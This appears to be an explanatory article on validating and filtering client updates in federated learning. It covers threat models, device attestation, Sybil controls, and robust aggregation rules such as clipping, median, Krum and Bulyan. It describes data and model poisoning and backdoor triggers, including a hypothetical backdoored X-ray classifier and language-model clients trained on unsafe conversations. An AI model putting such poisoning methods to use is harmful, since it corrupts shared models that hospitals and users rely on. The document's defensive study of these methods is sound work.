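# Validating and filtering client updates in federated learning: methods, limits of automation, and human oversight

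## How federated learning works and what the server sees

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many participants keep to themselves. The participants, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting change to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A coordinating server combines these changes into a new shared model and sends it out again. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the name and the standard method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They designed it for phones, because what people type and photograph is useful for training but often too private to upload. Medicine has a similar problem. Boutros (2026) points out in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* that the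 total number of patients may be large, but their records sit in many separate health systems that cannot easily pool them.

Under this arrangement, the server must decide which client updates to build into the model without seeing the data behind them.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides each round into five steps. First, the server selects some of the available clients; a phone, for example, may have to be idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The selected clients then download the current model and a training program. Each client runs the program on its own data, usually with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps to reduce errors. The server then collects and aggregates the results. Finally, it applies the aggregate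 to the shared model, which is used to start the next round.

The formula for the fourth step is the aggregation rule. The standard one is federated averaging:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

Here wₜ stands for the parameters at the start of round t, and the client update Δₖ is client k's parameters after local training minus wₜ. Client k holds nₖ training examples, and n is the total for all clients in the round, so a client with more data gets more weight. McMahan and colleagues average the clients' whole models instead of their changes, but the result is the same because the weights add up to one. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), a study of attacks on deployed systems, averages the changes, and the server also multiplies the average by its own step size.

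In a simple example, a model has one parameter, currently 0.50, and two clients train it. Client A has 900 examples, and its training moves the parameter to 0.60, an update of +0.10. Client B has 100 examples and ends at 0.10, an update of −0.40. The server weights each update by the client's share of the examples and computes 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × (−0.40) = 0.05, so the new value is 0.55. B's update was four times as large as A's but had a ninth of the weight. In a real model the server repeats this calculation for every parameter, and even the small image networks that McMahan and colleagues tested had between about 200,000 and 1.7 million parameters.

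The formula does not limit the size of an update. If B had sent −4.00, the parameter would have fallen to 0.19. The example counts also come from the clients, and the server has no direct way to verify them. If B had reported 900 examples, the two clients would have had equal weight and the result would have been 0.35.

Every client in a round starts from the same model because averaging networks that started from different parameters can produce a much worse one. McMahan and colleagues tested this by training two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. When the networks started from different random parameters, their average performed far worse than either one. Starting both from the same parameters produced an average with a lower error on the full training set than the better of the two.

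### Phones and organisations

Federations come in two main kinds. In a cross-device federation the clients are phones or other consumer devices, and in a cross-silo federation they are organisations. Avent and colleagues give typical figures for both:

| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | up to 10 billion | 2 to 100 |
| Clients in one round | 50 to 5,000 | most of them |
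| Identity | no client identifiers | the server can address each client by name |
| Repeat participation | usually once per model | round after round |
| Availability | a fraction at any time; 5% or more drop out of a round | almost always available |

These differences determine which checks are possible. A server that trains on phones generally has no record of what a given phone sent last week, and its operator has no one to contact about it. With hospitals, the server can keep a history for each one, and the operator can ask hospital staff what changed. However, a single bad hospital contributes a sizeable share of every round, while a single bad phone among thousands may not matter much.

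The best-known systems in production are cross-device. By 2019, Google was training parts of its Gboard keyboard this way, and Apple was doing the same with its QuickType keyboard. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people who work on cross-silo projects and found that adoption was still limited. One platform developer said the main bottlenecks were more organisational and contractual than technical.

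Cross-silo systems do exist, though. According to Deutsche Telekom's *Sovereign connectivity for medical research* (2026), hospitals that work with the company Apheris train models on their own premises and send the parameters to a cloud in Germany, where Apheris combines them. By the vendors' own figures, one Apheris network covers data from more than 50,000 patients, and nine pharmaceutical companies train models together in another. 聯合新聞網's *衛福部啟動跨國聯邦學習平台 強化智慧醫療效能*, a newspaper report from January 2026, describes a platform in Taiwan that links sixteen hospitals, keeps patient records inside them and combines the trained parameters on a server run by the health ministry.

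### Why honest updates differ

Clients' data are heterogeneous, or non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), meaning that they come from different distributions. Honest updates can therefore differ from one another, so an unusual update is less suspect than it would be if every client held a random sample of the same data.

Avent and colleagues list several ways client data can differ. The inputs may differ, as when people write the same words with a different slant. The mix of labels may differ, since pictures of kangaroos come from Australia or from zoos. One label may cover things that vary in appearance by place, such as parked cars with and without snow on them. The same input may also get different labels, as when two people read different feelings into a sentence. Clients also hold very different amounts of data, and the set of available clients changes with the time of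 day, since phones tend to be charging at night.

Chest X-rays show how large these differences can be. *Boosting multi-demographic federated learning for chest radiograph analysis using general-purpose self-supervised representations* (Lotfinia, Tayebiarasteh et al., 2025) describes a federation built from five public collections, each treated as a separate site. Four held X-rays of adults, with median ages from 49 to 62, and the fifth held X-rays of children, with a median age of 2. Pneumonia appeared in 12% of the children's images and in 1% to 5% of the adults'.

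The researchers compared federated training with each site training alone, using the AUROC, which is the chance that the model gives a random image with a finding a higher score than a random image without it. With federated training, the AUROC at the children's site rose from 76.7% to 77.4%, a difference well within what chance could produce. At the largest adult site it fell from 81.0% to 79.3%, a drop that was not due to chance. So a client can lose accuracy in a federation without any attack or software failure, and a drop at one site is weak evidence of a harmful update from another.

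In a hypothetical federation, twenty hospitals train a classifier to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Each has 5,000 labelled images, so each has a weight of 5%. Nineteen treat mostly adults, and the twentieth is a children's hospital with careful labels and working software. Its updates differ from the others in every round because small children's chests look different and pneumonia is more common among its patients. If the server discards those updates, the model loses its main source of information about children.

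### What reaches the server

In basic federated averaging, the server receives each client's new parameters and the number of examples used to train them. It can also see when each reply arrived and which clients never replied. In the hospital federation, it can identify which client sent each update. From the parameters, the server can compute an update's size and direction and compare it with the other nineteen. It can also load the update into the model and run the model on images the server holds.

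The server does not receive the images or the labels, and it cannot observe how the client ran the training. A hospital may have trained for ten passes over its data instead of one, used the wrong folder, or skipped training and made up the numbers it sent. Sagar, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, write that attacks may be easy for a client to carry out because both the data and the training are hidden from the server.

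McMahan and colleagues note that, for one simple kind of text model, a client's update can still reveal exactly which words the user typed. To prevent such leaks, many federations use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. The protocol also removes most of the evidence described above.

### Where harmful updates come from

A harmful update is one that damages the model, whatever the cause, and many causes are mundane. In their survey, Avent and colleagues mention software that inverts the pixels of an image or runs words together before training. An engineer with access to the data would notice either bug immediately, but the server cannot detect them directly. Labels can also be wrong, for example when a user taps "not relevant" by accident. Avent and colleagues judge that such failures generally do less damage than attacks but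 may well be more common.

Attacks can be grouped by aim. An untargeted attack is meant to make the model worse in general. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only on inputs with a certain feature, called the trigger, while the model works normally on all other inputs. In the survey's example, a model labels green cars as birds. The trigger can be a small mark added to the picture or a property the picture already has, such as the colour of the car, in which case the attacker need not alter the input. In the invented federation, a backdoored classifier might report healthy lungs whenever a certain mark appears in the corner of the X-ray.

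In federations that train language models, data that teaches unsafe behaviour is another source of harm. A client may train correctly, with no trigger and no faulty labels, but on conversations in which an assistant helps with dangerous requests, so the harm comes from what the model learns.

The server often cannot distinguish these causes using the numbers alone. Shejwalkar and colleagues observe that a deliberate untargeted attack and an arbitrary system failure are the same for the purpose of detection. An update far from the other nineteen could come from inverted pixels, an attacker, or images of two-year-olds at the children's hospital, and only the last of these belongs in the model.

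### Two routes for an attacker, and how to measure success

An attacker can attack the model in two ways. Data poisoning means corrupting a client's training data, for instance by changing labels, and then letting the normal training program run. Model poisoning means altering the update itself. Corrupting the data also changes the update, so data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning. Avent and colleagues conjecture that model poisoning is strictly stronger, though they knew of no formal proof.

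Simulations by Shejwalkar and colleagues also support this. On a handwriting task, a model trained without poisoning reached 83.4% accuracy. Data poisoning by one client in a thousand lowered accuracy to 81.4%, and model poisoning by one client in ten thousand lowered it to 73.4%. In both cases, the server used plain averaging with no defence.

A fall in accuracy is a fair measure of an untargeted attack but nearly useless for detecting a backdoor, since a good backdoor doesn't change overall accuracy. Researchers therefore also report the attack success rate, the share of triggered or targeted inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Suppose 200 X-rays show pneumonia and carry the trigger, and the hospital classifier labels 180 of them healthy. The attack success rate is 90%. This figure needs a baseline because a clean model also makes mistakes. If a clean model would have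 missed 20 of the same 200 images, ten of the 90 percentage points are ordinary error. Sagar and colleagues describe one published attack that reached 100% on the attacker's task after a single round.

A server running a live federation usually cannot compute an attack success rate, because it lacks the backdoor's trigger. Researchers who plant their own backdoors have the trigger and can compute the rate.

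### Four things to do with an update

The server can accept an update, limit it, hold it for review or exclude it. In the two-client example, if the server accepts B's update of −0.40, the parameter moves from 0.50 to 0.55. If it limits B's influence by halving the update to −0.20, the parameter moves to 0.57. If it excludes B, only A's update remains and the parameter moves to 0.60.

Holding B's update also gives 0.60 for now, unless the server pauses the round to wait. Meanwhile, the shared model keeps changing, so an update computed from an old version fits it less and less. Holding makes most sense when there is someone to ask about the update. A hospital can explain that its patients are children, for example, but a phone may never appear in the training run again.

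A sensible order of checks starts before any update arrives, when the people who run the federation decide which attackers to defend against and which clients to admit. The next step is to limit every client's updates, which takes little computation, and the simplest limit requires only the size of each update. Scoring takes more computation because the server has to compare updates with one another or with a client's past behaviour before it can exclude any. Testing an update's effect on the model is more demanding still because it requires labelled examples that resemble the clients' data, which the server may not have. For example, a server for twenty hospitals may have no X-rays of children.

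Privacy protection can leave the server without the individual updates that most of these checks need, and a language model needs different tests from an X-ray classifier. The filter, which scores updates and excludes or down-weights some of them, needs to be tested separately before anyone relies on it. Those tests should measure, among other things, false exclusion, which is the removal of an honest client's update. People review the cases that the automatic checks cannot settle. They can telephone a client, such as the children's hospital, but they cannot judge an update by reading its million numbers.

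## Deciding which threats matter and who may take part

Before choosing any checks, the people who run a federation need a threat statement, which is a short description of the attacker's aim, knowledge, access and share of the clients. Without one, they may choose a defence that works against one faulty hospital in twenty but fails when three hospitals cooperate, or a defence against thousands of hijacked phones that takes more resources than the risk justifies.

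### Writing a threat statement

Shejwalkar and colleagues divide most of these into finer categories. The attacker may or may not see the shared model's parameters. Some attackers can only corrupt a client's data once, before training begins, while others can rewrite that client's updates in every round.

Some combinations of attacker ability and knowledge are unrealistic. Anyone who controls the training software on a phone also sees the model the server sends it, but someone who can only corrupt the phone's data normally doesn't see the model and so can't adapt to it. For untargeted attacks on production systems, Shejwalkar and colleagues keep only two cases: data poisoning prepared once without seeing the model, and model poisoning adjusted every round by an attacker who sees the full model.

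That shortlist suits phones better than hospitals. In a cross-silo federation, such as a group of hospitals, every client usually receives the model in every round, so an employee who can change X-ray labels might also be able to see how the model responds and adjust the labels accordingly.

A threat statement for the invented federation of twenty hospitals might assume that one hospital may send harmful updates in every round, by mistake or on purpose. That hospital receives each new model and knows the aggregation rule, but it has no access to the other hospitals' images. Its updates may lower the model's accuracy or plant a backdoor. Under this statement, the defences need not withstand two hospitals acting together.

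Several aggregation rules need the number of bad clients as a setting. People can at least debate that number for twenty hospitals, but it is much harder to estimate for a billion phones, and researchers have disagreed about it by a factor of a thousand or more.

### The case for very small shares

Earlier studies of untargeted attacks commonly assumed that the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues objected in 2021 that this was unrealistic for phones. Google's Gboard keyboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker with a quarter of its clients would control 250 million phones. The researchers argued that an attacker could realistically poison the data of at most about 0.1% of devices, and the updates of at most about 0.01%.

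For Gboard, those ceilings would still mean a million and 100,000 phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a device costs about $25, so 100,000 would cost about $2.5 million. The attacker would also have to avoid malware detection and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. A team with that much control over people's phones could make money more directly by stealing passwords.

The ceilings are expert judgements based on surveys and discussion among specialists, including a Google workshop, rather than on a count of compromised phones. Two of the four authors worked at Google.

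The experiments simulated three tasks with plain averaging and then with several defences. The table gives the accuracies for plain averaging from the paper's introduction.

| | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10 | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | handwritten characters | small photographs | shopping records |
| Clients | 34,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Clients drawn per round | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Rounds | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
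| Accuracy without attack | 83.4% | 86.6% | 85.4% |
| Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | 81.4% | 85.1% | 85.3% |
| Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients | 73.4% | 82.9% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested robust aggregation rules, which are designed to limit the influence of a minority of bad updates. At the same shares, these rules kept the loss to one percentage point or less. Norm clipping, which caps the size of each update and takes almost no computation, protected the model about as well as the rules that need more. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients sending poisoned updates, the model lost less than five points with norm clipping. They concluded that simple limits requiring little computation are enough for production systems.

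The same paper gives inconsistent figures for plain averaging on FEMNIST. Its introduction reports a loss of two points from data poisoning and ten from model poisoning, but its results section reports about five and two. The smallest share of clients, 0.01%, is also a problem because it amounts to a tenth of a client out of 1,000 and half a client out of 5,000. The paper doesn't explain how either case was simulated.

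### How often a bad client turns up

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the resilience of plain averaging to sampling. The server draws only a few clients in each round, so many rounds contain no bad client at all. If a share p of a very large population is compromised and the server draws m clients at random, the chance of at least one bad client in the round is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With 50 clients per round this gives:

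| Compromised share | Chance of at least one bad client in a round | Expected number of such rounds in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 5 |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 49 |
| 1% | 39.5% | 395 |
| 20% | over 99.99% | about 1,000 |

The problem depends heavily on the assumed share of clients that send bad updates. At 20%, the server has to deal with bad updates in practically every round, while at 0.01% it receives one about every 200 rounds.

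Even if only 0.01% of clients are compromised, the chance of completing 1,000 rounds without selecting one is under 1%. Under plain averaging, a single malicious update can be enough to damage the model, because nothing limits the update's size. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves write that model poisoning stops all further learning once the server selects one compromised client.

The models in the table probably kept most of their accuracy partly because each was scored by the highest accuracy it reached in any round. On FEMNIST, 500 rounds at 0.01% should include two or three with a bad client, but a model that climbed to 80% and then collapsed would count as having lost only a few points. The plain-averaging results therefore show that a good model existed at some stage, and an operator would need saved copies and a reliable test to recover it. The results with norm clipping are more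 reassuring because one clipped update can move the model only a little.

Real rounds often have more than 50 clients. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's production system for Android phones, which typically used a few hundred devices per round. With 300 devices, the chance of at least one bad client rises to about 3% if 0.01% of clients are bad, and 26% if 0.1% are. Each client has less weight in a larger average, but a bad client can make up for this by sending a larger update if update size is not limited.

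The formula also assumes that every client is equally likely to take part. But Google's server could sample only from phones that were connected and met the conditions for training, such as charging. The risk therefore depends on the attacker's share of those phones. A rack of phones kept plugged in all day could make up a larger share of the sample than of all installations.

### What the 2021 study leaves open

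Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, so the conclusion that limits that need little computation are enough does not carry over to backdoors, which have to change far fewer of the model's answers. Their appendix cites work in which a single attacker made a model misclassify one chosen input with 100% success under plain averaging, and evidence that simple label changes can plant a backdoor despite strong defences.

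Later work supports the general complaint that threats are inflated, but still finds backdoors to be a problem. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, criticise studies that let attackers take part in every round. In their example, a federation draws ten of its 100 clients per round. An attacker would need to control about 70 clients to have a 99% chance of holding at least four of those ten places.

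Another of their examples is less convincing because it considers only one client. They correctly calculate that a given client has only a 0.001% chance of being selected in five consecutive rounds, and call such an attack almost impossible. If the attacker controls ten of the 100 clients, the chance that at least one of them is selected in each of five consecutive rounds is about 13%.

Chen and colleagues then ran six backdoor attacks with 1% to 10% of the 100 clients compromised, random selection and no robust defence. They averaged the attack success rate over the last tenth of training to limit the influence of any single round. Several attacks still worked well on photographs, film reviews and news articles. Results on tables of records were much less consistent, and in one case a high success rate came with a collapse in ordinary accuracy that an operator would notice.

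This is good evidence that random selection alone does not remove backdoors. It doesn't show what happens at the shares of compromised clients that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, since even 1% is ten times their maximum for data poisoning and a hundred times their maximum for model poisoning. The preprint is also unfinished and leaves out its results for untargeted attacks.

The ceilings depend on keeping fake accounts out. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems already do this, and argue that a company facing millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before it starts federated learning. *XFED* (2026), a paper on model poisoning, accepts that identity checks limit fake clients but disagrees about real devices, arguing from past malware cases that an attacker could infect a significant proportion of them. Neither side has measured the share of compromised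 devices in a working federation.

In a small federation of twenty hospitals, one bad hospital is already 5% of the clients, and sampling can't keep it out of most rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 50 organisations and found that poisoned data had a negligible effect, even when it was concentrated in a few of them. But the many honest organisations in that simulation outweighed the bad ones.

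Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, got a different result with ten simulated hospitals of very unequal size. Their model used data from 546,028 admissions to predict deaths in hospital. Without an attack, its AUROC was about 0.87, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They then reversed the labels at the largest hospital, which held 19% of the data in one of their random splits. With averaging, the mean AUROC over three runs fell to 0.746, because one run dropped to 0.480 while the other two were barely affected. When they reversed the labels at the two largest hospitals, the mean was 0.411.

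Replacing the average of each parameter with its median, a simple defence, kept the AUROC at 0.89 in both cases. Going without a defence was dangerous here, and many operators may be doing so, since only three of the 14 federated learning platforms and simulators that Chen and colleagues list offer a robust aggregation rule.

### Checking devices

An operator can reduce the attacker's share before looking at any update. For phones, the main tool is attestation, in which a device supplies signed evidence that its hardware and software are genuine. Google wanted people to take part anonymously, so it could not ask them to log in. Instead, Bonawitz and colleagues used Android's attestation service to help ensure that only real devices running the real app could join.

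Device attestation makes it harder to imitate a thousand phones with a program on a rented computer, or to join with a modified app, but it does not check what people type. Bonawitz and colleagues say their design does not address the threat of content farms, where people use large numbers of untampered phones to steer a model. Ordinary data poisoning and honest mistakes in the data can pass for the same reason.

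Google's newer design does not close this gap. In *Confidential Federated Computations*, Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) use attestation mainly to let the phone verify the server's software before uploading anything. Similar proof about the client would require secure hardware on phones, which they write is not widely available. Google instead publishes the client code, which lets outsiders inspect the intended program but doesn't prove that a particular phone ran it.

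The same design can limit how often a phone contributes, for example to once every 24 hours. The phone checks this limit against its own log of past contributions. The limit is meant to protect privacy, and it does so when the phone follows the protocol, but an attacker who controls the phone could presumably falsify the log.

A system can check a device without revealing who owns it. In *End-to-End Verifiable Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024), an authority signs a certificate for each sensor. The sensor then proves that it holds a valid certificate without disclosing which one, and receives an anonymous handle for training. Registration happens only once, so it cannot detect later tampering with the sensor.

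### Keeping out fake accounts

In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many clients. This defeats any rule that relies on an honest majority, because the attacker can keep adding accounts. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) mentions managing identities and limiting how many new clients can join each round as controls. The limit gives the operator time to notice a sudden influx, but it does little against a patient attacker, who can add ten accounts a round and have a thousand after a hundred rounds.

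Stricter control is possible with hospitals because public authorities already license them. In the system that Tertulino and colleagues built, a licensing board or health ministry checks a hospital's documents and signs a digital credential with an expiry date. A shared ledger then accepts contributions only from accounts with a valid credential. The authority can also revoke the credential.

The experiment added up to 15 fake accounts to the ten simulated hospitals. When five fakes sent identical random updates, the AUROC fell to 0.568 with plain averaging but held at 0.892 with the median. With ten fakes, half of all participants, the median's AUROC fell to 0.500. The credential check rejected every fake contribution, and the AUROC stayed at 0.873 even with 15 fakes.

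That result follows almost directly from the design, as the authors acknowledge, because an account without a credential cannot contribute, whatever it sends. The check is only as reliable as the authority that issues the credentials, and it does not protect against a licensed hospital with reversed labels. In the simulations, combining credentials with the median handled both problems.

The ledger is optional if the members trust the server to check certificates. The researchers estimated that each round with ten hospitals would cost about $28 on Ethereum's main network, at the prices they assumed, and about $0.14 on a network built on top of it.

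### What a membership contract can do

Shejwalkar and colleagues rely on contracts to dismiss model poisoning in cross-silo federations. An outsider would have to break into a bank's or hospital's professionally maintained systems and keep access during training. A member that attacked the others would risk a breach of contract and possibly criminal charges. This argument is reasonable for deliberate attacks, but it isn't an experimental result, and it depends on someone being able to discover the breach.

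Contracts do little to deter accidents, because a hospital that has mislabelled its X-rays doesn't know it is breaking any agreement. Nor does a hospital whose systems are controlled by an intruder. The agreement can still help if it covers these cases directly. The twenty hospitals could agree on what counts as pneumonia, which version of the training software to run, and who answers questions when an update looks wrong. They could also agree in advance on how to exclude a member after a dispute.

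### Capping the data from one client

A client with more data gets more weight under federated averaging. It also takes more training steps, so its update may be larger. In their strongest data-poisoning tests, Shejwalkar and colleagues gave each bad client 20,000 to 50,000 examples, while honest clients had about 20 in one image task and about 50 in the other. When they held the poisoned data to 100 times the honest average, it had a negligible effect under the robust rules, but its effect under plain averaging varied by task. They recommend capping the amount of data per client as a simple defence against untargeted data poisoning.

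The training program can limit how many examples it uses, but an attacker who has replaced the program can ignore that limit. The operator can instead have the server cap the example count it uses to weight each client's update. Suppose nineteen hospitals each report 5,000 images and the twentieth falsely reports 95,000. Without a cap, the twentieth gets half the total weight. If the server counts at most 10,000 images from any hospital, the twentieth's share falls to 9.5%.

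An honest hospital with 95,000 images would lose the same influence, and the model would learn less from its patients. The cap also does not change the values inside an update, so it cannot stop model poisoning. An attacker with ten accounts can use the full allowance ten times, so caps need some control over fake accounts to work.

### Checking the format

The server can first reject any update that has the wrong number of parameters, contains a value that is not a finite number, or did not start from the current model. These checks take little computation and are worth having even when nobody expects an attack. If one client sends an entry that is not a number, plain averaging passes the error into the shared model. The server can then consider whether the contents of the remaining updates are plausible.

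Tertulino and colleagues add a check on where each update came from. Each hospital first registers a digital fingerprint of its update under its own account, and the server accepts only an update that matches. In their tests, this caught every attempt to swap an update after registration or to submit it under another sender's name. The check does not assess the quality of the original update.

Records of the training process can expose other faults. The phones in Google's system logged each step of a round without identifying the user. An error just after training began pointed to a problem with the model, while an error during upload pointed to the network. Bonawitz and colleagues found from these logs that some phones were training when they should not have been. But such logs may not reveal that a hospital's software inverts every X-ray, because the hospital can still complete each step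 normally and send a correctly formatted update under its own name.

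## Combining updates so that no single client dominates

The server combines the updates that pass the format checks. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that under any weighted average, a single bad client who knows the other updates can force the result to any value. A "Byzantine" participant is one that may send anything, through malice or malfunction. The robust rules below limit the damage without the server having to identify which clients are at fault.

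Suppose seven hospitals send these updates for one parameter: 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and −10. The first six are honest and average 1.0, so a good rule should return something close to 1.0. The plain average of all seven is −4.0 / 7 = −0.57, which moves the model in the wrong direction.

In the formulas below, m is the number of clients in the round, f is the number of bad ones, d is the number of parameters, and Δₖ is client k's update. All clients have equal weight unless otherwise stated.

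### Norm clipping

Norm clipping shortens large updates before averaging them. The norm of an update, written ‖Δₖ‖, is its length: the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the version that Shejwalkar and colleagues describe, the server averages the values

Δₖ · min(1, C / ‖Δₖ‖)

Clipping shrinks any update longer than the limit C to length C, keeping its direction, and leaves the others unchanged. With C = 1.5, the −10 becomes −1.5, the seven values add up to 4.5, and their average is 0.64.

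The average is still well below 1.0 because the clipped value points in the wrong direction. Tightening the limit to 1.0 raises the average only to 0.67 and also shrinks the two honest updates of 1.1 and 1.2.

Norm clipping takes very little computation because the server only has to measure and scale each update. The damage that bad clients can do grows in proportion to their number, so there is no particular share of bad clients at which clipping suddenly fails.

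A single client always keeps some influence over the average. With twenty equally weighted hospitals, one hospital can still move it by up to C/20 in every round. If C is 1.5, that is 0.075 per round, and twenty rounds of pushing in the same direction add up to 1.5. Honest hospitals may undo part of this, because once the model starts to misread ordinary X-rays, training on those X-rays pushes it back. But that training may leave a backdoor in place if the trigger never appears in their images.

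### Median and trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter separately. For parameter j, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, define it as

gⱼ = median(Δ₁ⱼ, …, Δₘⱼ)

In order, the seven values are −10, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, so the median is the fourth value, 1.0. It would be 1.0 whatever the seventh hospital sent. More generally, if fewer than half of the clients are bad, they cannot push the median outside the range of the honest values.

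The median ignores how far the other values lie from the middle, so it can discard honest clients' updates. Suppose a model has three parameters, and three clients each raise a different one by 1 and leave the other two unchanged. Averaging would raise all three parameters by 1/3. The median of 1, 0 and 0 is 0 for each parameter, so the model would not change.

The trimmed mean keeps more. For each parameter, the server removes the largest and the smallest values, a share β of the clients at each end, and averages the rest:

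gⱼ = (sum of the remaining values) / ((1 − 2β)m)

Trimming one value from each end removes −10 and 1.2. The other five add up to 4.8, so the trimmed mean is 0.96. This is slightly below 1.0 because trimming also removed a high value from an honest client. The median and the trimmed mean both require sorting, which takes somewhat more computation than averaging but is still practical for large rounds.

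The operator has to choose a β that is at least the share of bad clients and less than one half. A needlessly large β throws away honest values. The median does not require an estimate of that share.

Yin and colleagues also worked out how the error depends on the amount of data. Suppose each client holds N examples drawn from the same distribution and a share α of the clients is bad. For problems whose error has a single lowest point, the trimmed mean's error is of the order of

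α/√N + 1/√(Nm)

and no rule can improve on that order. The median has an additional term of 1/N. For twenty hospitals with 5,000 images each, this is 0.0002, well below the 0.003 that comes from ordinary sampling (the second term above). For 1,000 phones with 20 examples each, it is 0.05, and the sampling term is only 0.007. The formulas leave out constants, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the median suits hospitals better than phones.

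In one test, 40 machines trained a simple classifier to recognize handwritten digits. When 5% of the machines had wrong labels, the classifier's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% with plain averaging, but was 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean.

### Geometric median

The geometric median treats each update as a single point in space. It is the point z with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

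minimise Σₖ αₖ ‖z − Δₖ‖

where αₖ is the client's weight. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, apply this to the clients' whole models, which gives the same result because every client starts from the same model.

With only one parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so it is again 1.0 for the seven hospitals. With several parameters, the two can differ. For the three clients that each raised a different parameter, the geometric median is a third for each parameter, the same as the average.

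No simple formula gives the answer directly, so the server approximates it by repeated averaging. In each pass, the server divides each update's weight by the update's distance from the previous result. The first pass starts from the plain average of −0.57. The value −10 is about six times as far from that average as the value 1.0, so it gets about a sixth of the weight. The first pass gives 0.69 and the second gives 0.89. The rule doesn't discard any updates, but distant ones end up with very little weight.

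The geometric median stays bounded as long as bad clients hold less than half of the total weight. If hospitals are weighted by their number of images, a single hospital with more than half of the images could control the result.

Pillutla and colleagues designed their version to work with secure aggregation, and it needs about three times as much communication as plain averaging. It allows for clients with bad updates but assumes that every client follows the protocol during the averaging passes.

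### Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, selects one client's update and uses it as the result for the whole round. The server gives each update a score, the sum of its squared distances to its m − f − 2 nearest neighbours:

s(i) = Σ ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖²

The lowest score wins. With seven hospitals and one assumed attacker, each update has 7 − 1 − 2 = 4 neighbours:

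| Update | Squared distances to its four nearest neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 1.0 (both) | 0 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 1.2 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.09 | 0.18 |
| −10 | 116.64 + 118.81 + 121 + 121 | 477.45 |

Krum therefore selects 1.0. The server leaves the most distant updates out of each score because bad clients could otherwise work together to distort the scores.

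The original proof requires 2f + 2 < m, where f is the number of bad clients and m is the total, so it allows up to eight bad clients out of twenty. A slightly changed version in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) works for any number of bad clients below half.

Krum requires the server to compare every pair of updates across all d parameters. That is 190 pairs for twenty hospitals, which is no burden, but 44,850 for 300 phones. The larger drawback is that Krum uses only one client's update in each round, so with twenty hospitals it discards the other nineteen updates.

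Multi-Krum reduces this waste by averaging several selected updates. In the original version, the server selects one update with Krum, removes it from the list and repeats until it has selected q updates. The proof requires 2f + 2 < m − q. A faster version calculates the scores once and averages the q updates with the lowest scores. In the example, with q = 4, it would average 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1 and return 1.0.

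Blanchard and colleagues left open whether Multi-Krum, the faster version of Krum, was robust. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) proved a bound for a slightly altered form of Multi-Krum. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) give what they call the first proof that Multi-Krum itself is robust. They find that its error bounds are never worse than Krum's and better in realistic cases.

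Both rules use an update's total distance from the others, which can hide a large change to a single parameter when the model has many. If two honest updates differ by 0.01 in each of a million parameters, the distance between them is 10. Another update that differed from the first by 10 in a single parameter, and matched it in all the rest, would be just as close to it.

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) introduced Bulyan to close this gap. The server first selects m − 2f updates by repeatedly applying a rule such as Krum. Then, for each parameter, it averages the m − 4f selected values closest to their median. Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 clients, so it takes at least seven to tolerate one bad client.

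In the example, Bulyan's first step keeps five updates, and its second averages the three values closest to their median. Even if −10 passed the first step, it could not be among those three, so the result must lie between 0.8 and 1.2. Bulyan's drawbacks are that it discards both whole updates and individual values, and that it takes at least as much computation as Krum.

### Centred clipping and the use of history

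Ordinary clipping limits an update's distance from zero. Centred clipping limits its distance from a reference point v, which is usually the previous round's result. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, define the new result as

v + (1/m) Σₖ (Δₖ − v) · min(1, τ / ‖Δₖ − v‖)

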